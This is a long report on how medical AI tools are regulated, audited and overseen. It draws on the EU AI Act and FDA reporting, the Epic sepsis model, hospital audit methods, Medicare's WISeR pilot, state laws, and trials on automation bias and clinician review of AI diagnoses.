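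Article 73 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. Medical device developers, however, report deaths and serious harm through device vigilance and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental-rights law. If the X-ray triage device misses a pneumothorax and the patient dies, the imaging company files a vigilance report. If the company finds that the device misses far more cases in one ethnic group, it may also have to report this under Article 73, provided the gap amounts to illegal discrimination. Both articles will apply to devices from August 2028.

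### Why a missed diagnosis rarely leads to a report

These channels work reasonably well when an infusion pump stops during treatment, because a nurse sees it happen, an engineer can take the pump apart, and everyone agrees that the pump failed.

When the X-ray device misses a pneumothorax, it shows no visible fault. The radiologist who finds the collapsed lung three hours later may not think about the software at all. Even one who does may decide there is nothing to report, because the manual lists a sensitivity of 90%, which means the device is expected to miss about one pneumothorax in ten. American rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or to perform as intended, and it is hard to show that a single miss was either.

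A device's fault may be visible only in numbers combined across hospitals. In a hypothetical case, 40 hospitals use a device to detect pneumothorax, each sees 20 cases a month, and a software update to a popular scanner lowers the device's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Each hospital goes from about two misses a month to about four. A hospital would get four or more misses in about one month in eight even if nothing had changed, so no single hospital has much reason to worry. Across all 40, misses rise from about 80 to 160 a month, far more than chance could explain. But no American rule requires the hospitals to count their misses or send the counts to the company.

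The sepsis alert's developer files no reports, because it maintains that the alert isn't a medical device. A hospital can report voluntarily to the FDA, but someone must first link a late diagnosis to the alert's failure to appear.

### What the reports and recalls contain

Researchers searching the FDA's adverse-event database for devices, long known as MAUDE, have found few reports about AI and even fewer about wrong diagnoses. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood-glucose meter, accounted for more than 90% of the reports. Lin and colleagues found adverse events for only 36 of the 691 devices covered by their study of FDA summaries. They counted 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

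The other 655 devices may still have caused harm. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the events described in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The FDA did not design its reporting form for AI, and people can complete it without giving the model's version or the input that led to the error.

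In *More than algorithms*, David Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 93% involved problems with the device, most commonly caused by the data going into it, such as a poor image. The other 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device and were about four times as likely to involve harm. Monitoring only the model's accuracy would miss most of these cases.

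Recalls give a somewhat better picture of accuracy faults. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation. This early peak may mean that testing before release was too weak, or that companies look hardest for faults in the first year.

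The FDA seems to agree that it needs better evidence. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and accepted responses until 1 December. It acknowledged that tests on stored data may not predict how a device behaves as patients and practice change. It asked which measures people use, where they get the data, how much decline should trigger a response, and how clinicians' behaviour affects the results. The request created no duties. The FDA can order studies of certain devices after they go on sale, but no general rule requires the developer of a 510(k) device to keep measuring its accuracy.

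### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can find problems that never reach the regulator. The best-known case is a study of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using at the time. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with actual sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

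Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan it was 0.63. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model gave alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, who had not received timely antibiotics. These patients were the most likely to have benefited from an alert.

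Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Tuning the threshold could have improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it couldn't have raised the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also assumed that hospitals would do this tuning, though many had no staff for it.

In 2022 Epic released a revised model with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use, according to the news site STAT. A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) showed another reason for the gap. Much of the original model's apparent accuracy came from data that existed because a doctor already suspected an infection. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62%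 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

No regulator ordered either study. Michigan had the data, statisticians and permission to publish, but most hospitals lack at least one of these.

### How a hospital can audit a tool

Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues (2022) set out an audit method in *The medical algorithmic audit*. A team defines the scope, maps how the tool fits into patient care, collects documents and data, tests the tool, and decides what to change. Using a technique from engineering, the team lists every way the tool could fail and rates each failure by how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how easily someone would notice it. For the sepsis alert, a late lactate result would rank high because it is fairly common and very hard to notice.

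The hospital begins with an inventory of its tools, recording each one's version, developer, current threshold, the wards that use it, and the person responsible for it. Some tools are easy to miss because record software often comes with predictive tools built in, and a department may have switched one on years ago without telling anyone.

The hospital then does local validation, which means running the model on its own past records and comparing the scores with what happened. If the true sensitivity is about 80%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 sepsis cases, or about 5,000 admissions if one patient in 20 develops sepsis. A rural hospital with 1,500 admissions a year would have only 75 cases, and its estimate could be off by 9 points in either direction. That would still be enough to detect a large shortfall, such as an alert that catches 50% of cases instead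 of 80%.

Testing a model on past records can be misleading, because they include results that hadn't arrived when the model would have needed them. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the software on live patients and showing the output only to the audit team. Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran one in Toronto for a model that analyzes ultrasound images of children's kidneys. Its area under the curve fell from about 0.90 in development to about 0.50 in the trial, partly because the patients' ages and the image format were different. The team found this out before any doctor had relied on the model. If a tool works, a silent trial means patients go without its help for a few months, but that seems a fair trade when the tool is untested.

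The hospital can also use the trial's results to choose a threshold. The following invented results for the sepsis alert are per 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom develop sepsis.

| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 32 | 18 | 38 | 46% |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 190 | 19% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 catches eight more patients but adds about seven false alerts for each of them. Lowering it further to 50 catches another four but adds about 24 false alerts for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alerts the nurses can answer properly, so they should help decide. The hospital should also record its reasons, since a patient's family may later ask why the threshold was 60.

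Error analysis means reading the individual failures. Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed in 2020 why this matters for a tool like the X-ray device. They tested a model that detected pneumothorax in a large public set of chest X-rays, and its area under the curve was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but 0.77 for those without one, who most needed the diagnosis. The model had apparently learned to detect drains. An auditor who looked through 50 missed cases would probably have noticed that few of them had a drain.

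A model with good average results still needs an audit. In 2022 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a hip-fracture model that had outperformed radiologists in a test. They found that it made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. At an outside hospital, the original threshold gave a different balance of missed fractures and false alarms.

Once a sepsis alert tool is in use, the hospital needs to review it periodically. Each month it can check the number of alerts, the share of missing inputs and the average score, which takes little work once someone has written the query. Every quarter, a clinician can read the charts behind 100 alerts. If 30% of alerts used to be correct and that rate hasn't changed, normally between about 21% and 39% of the sample would be correct, so a fall to 14% would stand out. To find missed cases, the reviewer has to check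 which patients treated for sepsis had no alert.

These reviews can mistake a successful alert for a false alarm. If a nurse responds to an alert and early treatment stops an infection from turning into sepsis, the chart may show an alert and no sepsis. An alert that helps prevent more cases can therefore appear less accurate. Reviewers can reduce this problem by recording whether the patient had a serious infection when the alert fired, but they can't eliminate it.

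The hospital should also decide in advance when it will withdraw the tool and who can order this overnight. For the sepsis alert, it might suspend use if sensitivity falls below 65% or if fewer than one alert in eight is correct for two quarters in a row. Switching the alert off can also be unsafe, because nurses who have relied on it for two years may check patients less often than they used to. The hospital therefore has to tell them that it is off and bring back the old checks on the same day.

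### How many hospitals check

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had evaluated one for bias. Hospitals that had high profit margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models were more likely to do these evaluations. In ONC's figures for 2024, about four-fifths of the hospitals using predictive models checked accuracy and about three-quarters checked for bias.

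That looks like quick progress, but the hospitals were reporting on their own work. A hospital that read the developer's validation report and tested 40 charts could have given the same answer as Michigan.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes hospitals and technology companies, published guidance on responsible AI. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. It recommends that hospitals ask developers how they tested a tool, validate it locally, and monitor it more closely where the risk is higher. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation by ignoring it.

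The most promising part is the proposal that hospitals report AI safety events confidentially to independent bodies, such as patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals. If the reports named the product and version, such a body could detect the rise from 80 to 160 missed pneumothoraces that no single hospital would notice. Federal law keeps most of this material out of court, which makes hospitals more willing to report but also means that an injured patient's family can't use it.

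### Medicare's checks on its AI contractors

A purchaser can also check companies that use AI on its behalf. The records of Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in six states in January 2026, show how one purchaser did this. Doctors in those states now seek approval before certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has six private companies assess the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

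The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March for records about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced a further 800 on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The new pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. Hanson quoted from them in a Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

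| Date | Company | CMS's complaint | Reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems that it said did not affect the reviews |
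| 17 March | Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None |

CMS could act on late responses because it had set a specific deadline. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, companies have 72 hours to answer a request and face corrective action if they miss that deadline. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing it, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). One request in the status reports that EFF published had gone unanswered for 83 days.

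The records are much less informative about the AI's accuracy. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved, but these counts don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Approvals are just as hard to interpret, because Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Some of the delays also came from technical faults outside the AI, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

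To measure accuracy, CMS would need independent clinicians to decide a sample of requests again without seeing the first decision. Its reporting guide describes audits and quality measures for the companies. EFF had asked for any tests of accuracy and bias, but it lists no results of such tests among the records released so far. In a June letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House members complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot.

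The blog Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The blog took these figures from a news report rather than from the records. The figures may not measure the AI's accuracy, because the Texas contractor, Cohere Health, says that its AI only automates approvals, according to *Physicians, Lawsuit Challenge Medicare’s WISeR Prior Auth Experiment* (2026). If so, the software passed the other 38% of requests to a person, and the 22-point difference isn't an error rate. Using the figures as evidence of wrongful AI denials would first require knowing what the software was allowed to decide.

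The way the companies are paid weakens the checks. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, although they lose the payment if the patient wins an appeal. CMS cuts the pay of companies with poor quality scores by only 5% to 10%, according to the reporting guide that EFF obtained. A company that lost 10% of its pay could make up for it with about 11% more denials, if each saved a similar amount and wasn't overturned on appeal.

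The pilot reduced the number of procedures in its first six months, according to a JAMA study summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Relative to other states, steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six pilot states and other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the programme. CMS chose these services because it considers many of them wasteful, so it probably wanted part of this fall. The study can't show how many of the patients who went without a procedure needed one.

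Nonalgorithmic argues that WISeR deserves some credit because the government checked its contractors and kept records that could become public. This is correct but incomplete. CMS found failures within weeks and sent letters demanding fixes, which is more than most hospitals do with their software suppliers. But the public learned about the letters at least seven months after CMS sent them, and only because someone sued.

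### Cost, small hospitals and independent auditors

From 28 December, American hospitals will have to do more of the monitoring themselves because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, federal rules will not require developers to monitor exempt tools after installation. Epic has promised to keep supplying documentation for its models (Yesil, 2026, *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*), but smaller developers will have no obligation to do the same.

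Jonathan Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that auditing two models at Stanford for reliability and fairness took 115 hours of work, spread over eight to ten months. A large hospital can do that much work for its riskiest tools, but not for all of them if it has 60. It should concentrate on tools where an error could kill someone quickly and staff would be unlikely to notice it. The sepsis alert is one such tool, while the monthly counts are enough for a model that predicts missed appointments.

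A rural hospital with one data analyst or none may not be able to spare 115 hours, and it has too few cases for precise results anyway. Several small hospitals that use the same record software could pool their data. If five of them each contributed 75 sepsis cases a year, the 375 cases would be enough to measure sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points. The hospitals would need lawyers as well as analysts, because they would have to agree on a definition of sepsis and let one team see all their records. The record-software company could pool the data more easily, since the hospitals are already its customers.

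But the company would then be evaluating its own product. Hospital staff have a conflict of interest too, because the people who run the audit may have recommended the purchase, and a bad result could be used against the hospital in court. A paid consultant may hope for another contract. CHAI once planned a network of independent laboratories to test health AI, and some members of Congress objected in 2024 that laboratories linked to large companies could judge those companies' competitors.

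No audit arrangement avoids every conflict of interest, but some are clearly worse than others. WISeR's contractors have a direct financial interest in the decisions CMS must check, so they shouldn't choose which cases the auditors see. The developer of the sepsis alert shouldn't choose the cases either. If the developer does the analysis, the hospital can still pick the sample, have its own clinicians decide who had sepsis before they see any scores, and keep the raw data so that someone else can repeat the calculation. A small hospital can do this for 50 charts in about two working days.

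## Clinician oversight: duties, patient notice and evidence that review works

An audit finds errors weeks or months after they happen. To catch errors before they hurt anyone, lawmakers and professional bodies mostly rely on a clinician who checks the software's output, such as the radiologist using the X-ray triage device or the nurse answering the sepsis alert.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly. The developer can build oversight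 measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

Article 26(2) requires hospitals and other deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article doesn't mention time, but a hospital that gave its radiologists ten seconds per image would find it hard to argue that it was giving them the necessary support.

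Both duties begin in August 2028 for medical devices, but the Commission has the power to limit the developer's duty before then. If it does, a hospital could have to find a competent person to oversee a device that the developer no longer has to make easy to oversee.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The 2026 amendment requires them only to take measures that support such knowledge, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment. A hospital now has to show what training it offered, but not that staff learned enough from it.

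*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also notes that a duty to make people aware of something is hard to enforce. The sepsis alert's developer can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the hospital decides how many patients are assigned to the nurse who gets the alert.

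### What professional bodies expect

The main American statement for doctors is the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), it holds doctors accountable for how they use AI and for the results, and says AI should only supplement their own judgement. The report isn't binding, but the federation represents 71 boards with the power to regulate doctors, according to a commentary published on JD Supra.

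Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, noted that the burden stays on the doctor even when the hospital supplied the software. This rule is harsh on employees. A doctor on the night shift didn't choose the sepsis alert, can't change its threshold of 60 and may never have seen its accuracy figures.

Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, divides the responsibility more sensibly. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* says doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, while those who created, tested or updated the tool, including employers, remain responsible for that work. William Fry's *Medical Council Publishes Statement on Use of AI in Clinical Decision-Making* reports that Ireland's Medical Council published its own statement of principles in October 2025, to be read with its guide to professional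 conduct.

Under the American Medical Association's 2023 principles, any clinical decision that AI influences should include specified points of human intervention, and a doctor should step in earlier when the possible harm is greater. In 2026 the association also asked the FDA for risk-based oversight of generative AI.

British regulators have received few AI-related complaints so far. The General Medical Council received eight about doctors in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two. The nursing regulator received five AI-related referrals over the same 18 months. These numbers are a poor measure of how often doctors misuse AI, because patients who don't know that software was involved can't complain about it.

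### State laws on decisions and notice

American states have gone further than the professional bodies by writing some of these expectations into law. Five of the most important statutes come from California and Texas.

| Law | In force since | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Health insurers | Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary |
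| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics, doctors' offices | Messages about a patient's clinical information written by generative AI must say so and explain how to reach a human |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Companies that review treatment requests for insurers | No automated system may make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Clinicians who use AI for diagnosis | They must review records created with AI, and tell patients that they use it |
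| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Whoever provides the care | Patients must learn of AI use by the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |

Both states' insurance laws let software approve a request without a human. This makes sense from the patient's side, since a wrong denial can keep a patient from getting treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. But the laws don't cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs, because their employers fund the health plans themselves and federal law keeps states from regulating such plans.

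AB 3030's notice requirement has a broad exception for messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. In a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four. AB 3030 would not have required notice to patients who received those messages, because a doctor had looked at them.

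The Texas laws have no such exception, but a hospital could satisfy HB 149 with a line in the admission papers saying it uses artificial intelligence. A more useful notice would take two sentences: "Software checks your record every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis and messages a nurse if your score is high. You can ask us for a record of your scores."

In the EU, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require hospitals to inform patients about an AI system only if its use is listed in Annex III and it helps make decisions about them. From December 2027, patients should therefore get a notice when an AI tool sorts them in an emergency department. They will not get one when their X-ray goes through the triage device, because that device is high-risk under device law rather than Annex III.

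### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has twice declined to override state AI laws. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) recounts. In December a similar measure was left out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws. The order doesn't displace those laws by itself, because executive orders lack the force of federal law, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) explains.

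In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". States could still enforce laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would instead set a federal minimum and override only the state laws that conflict with it, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI Activity and the Growing Tension Over State Preemption*.

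Congress does not appear to have passed either version by December 2026, so the five state laws still apply. If the White House version passed, the notice laws might survive as consumer protection laws. SB 1120 is harder to predict, because insurers could argue that requiring a human decision on every denial is an undue burden.

### What a real review needs

A doctor's signature on a decision doesn't prove that the doctor reviewed the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials prepared by a computer program, which is too little time to read a medical record. Cigna disputed the account and said the program sped up payment for routine tests.

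For a review to have a chance of catching errors, the reviewer needs five things:

- Time. The sepsis alert produces 135 alerts per 1,000 patients. At five minutes each, that is about 11 hours of nursing work, which the hospital has to find somewhere.
- Competence, both in the medicine and in how this tool fails. A radiologist who knows that the X-ray device was never tested on portable machines will trust it less in intensive care.
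- Independent information. The nurse can look at the patient, whose grey, sweating face isn't in the record. An insurance reviewer who reads only the software's summary of a case has nothing to check it against.
- Authority to overrule the tool without asking permission and without a penalty. If managers count overrides as errors, staff will stop overriding.
- A record of what the reviewer thought, what the software produced and what the reviewer then decided, with a reason if the two differed.

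Article 26(2) explicitly covers competence and authority, and its reference to support may also cover time. None of the five state laws sets a minimum review time, and a reviewer could comply with SB 1120 in a few seconds if the insurer's records looked right. Independent information probably matters most, because without it even a careful reviewer can only look for contradictions in the software's output.

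### What happens when the advice is wrong

Doctors interviewed for the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* recognised the risks but felt confident about managing them, though the trials suggest that this confidence is misplaced.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those with error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). Because the errors affected only half of the cases, the gap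 on those cases would be about 28 points if the advice on the other three did no harm.

The doctors knew about AI's weaknesses and were free to ignore its advice, which is roughly the situation Article 14 aims to create. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with advice from an ordinary model, and fell by 11 with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

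Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

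All of these participants judged invented or stored cases, and nobody's health depended on their judgments. Clinicians may be more careful with real patients. They are also busier, and they see errors in far fewer than half of cases, which probably makes them less suspicious.

### Whether explanations help

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model has reached its answer for a bad reason. They gave some participants an image that highlighted what the model had relied on. With the biased model, the highlights often fell on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. Accuracy still fell by 9 points, compared with 11 without the explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

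Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with 220 doctors and chest X-rays. Some saw advice that marked the suspicious area on the image, and others saw a more general explanation that compared the image with earlier examples. When the advice was right, doctors who saw the marked images diagnosed correctly 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the others. When it was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time. Marking the image made good advice more persuasive but didn't help doctors spot bad advice, so the coloured patch on the X-ray device's display is a weak safeguard.

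Researchers have also tried telling doctors how much to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI, tested a nudge meant to make them examine doubtful advice more closely. The trial's registration by the Lahore University of Management Sciences describes the nudge as a statement of the model's usual accuracy plus a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can work only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when its answer is wrong. A wrong answer marked as high-confidence could be more dangerous than one with no signal.

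### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Clinicians who review AI output also have to maintain their own skills. The best evidence that AI may erode those skills comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen.

| Colonoscopies | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
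|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they weren't beginners.

The study wasn't randomised, and other things may have changed. Colonoscopies done with the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although such software usually raises detection in trials. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months also seems short for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have been paying less attention, which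 would be easier to reverse.

For the X-ray device, the hospital could check this by switching off the flags on a random day each month and comparing how many pneumothoraces the radiologists find with and without them. Pilots practise flying by hand for the same reason. The hospital would have to accept that some urgent images wait longer on those days.

### When the software is more accurate

Everything so far assumes that the clinician is there to correct the machine. Increasingly, the machine is the one that is right.

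In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system starts with little information and has to ask questions and order tests. It uses an "orchestrator" that simulates a panel of experts, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The main test used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and a second set contained more typical emergency cases. The scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

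| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Critics of an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), objected that the doctors had to work without books or the internet. When the doctors could use them, their score on the difficult cases rose by 14 points but was still 47 points below MAI-DxO's.

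Suppose a doctor from this study reviews the system's answers to 100 difficult cases, and is equally likely to be right whether or not the system is. The system would be right and the doctor wrong in about 53 cases, and the doctor would be right and the system wrong in about six. When exactly one of them is right, it is the system nine times in ten, or about four times in five on the emergency cases. A doctor who overrode the system at every disagreement would do a great deal of harm.

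The doctors were generalists working alone, and EconoTimes notes that the study didn't include specialist teams. A family doctor who saw one of these cases in practice would refer the patient. Every case also came from a simulation. The journal's cases all had a diagnosis worth publishing, so they can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients talk to the system and doctors assess them independently.

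Another study, published in Science in April 2026, had a result similar to Microsoft's. It compared doctors with a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was an old model by late 2026, using written records of real emergency patients at the same Boston hospital. The model outperformed the doctors, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers tested it at three points between a patient's arrival and admission.

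### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose an AI tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A clinician reviews every case, corrects 20 of the errors, and overturns 40 correct answers. The number of errors rises from 50 to 70, even though the clinician caught 40% of the tool's mistakes and overturned only about 4% of its correct answers.

The reviewer could wrongly overturn any of the 950 correct answers but has only 50 errors to correct. In this table, the reviewer always catches 40% of errors, so as the tool improves, the reviewer has to overturn a smaller share of correct answers to fix as many errors as they introduce.

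| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct answers the reviewer can overturn before errors rise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

Counting errors equally may be unfair to the reviewer. If the 20 corrected errors would have killed people and the 40 new ones only led to an extra blood test, the review did far more good than harm. In this example, the good and harm are equal when a corrected error is, on average, twice as harmful as an introduced one.

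Real reviewers do seem to waste good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases in late 2023. There was no real difference between the doctors who could use GPT-4, who scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources, who scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments, many outside medicine, and found a similar pattern. Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when they were worse.

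A better procedure can recover some of the loss. In *Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised 70 clinicians. In the AI groups, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. These clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the AI-assisted clinicians could have been due to chance. The order made no significant difference, which is mildly surprising because the usual advice for avoiding automation bias is to form an opinion first.

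Doctors also did better with GPT-4 in a trial about choosing treatments, described in Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025). They scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, but took two minutes longer per case. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, wondered whether GPT-4 had improved the doctors' reasoning or merely made them slow down.

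### Whether to keep the clinician's sign-off

The best argument for a sign-off is that clinicians have information the software lacks. The nurse sees the patient, and the radiologist may remember that this patient had a chest drain removed yesterday. In the Microsoft study, by contrast, the case file contained everything relevant. Clinicians can also notice when a tool has failed completely, as when a broken laboratory connection feeds it yesterday's results. Their mistakes also vary from person to person, whereas a faulty model repeats the same mistake at every hospital that uses it.

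HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diagnoses to consider first. A doctor who knows this could check the list and mostly accept the final diagnosis.

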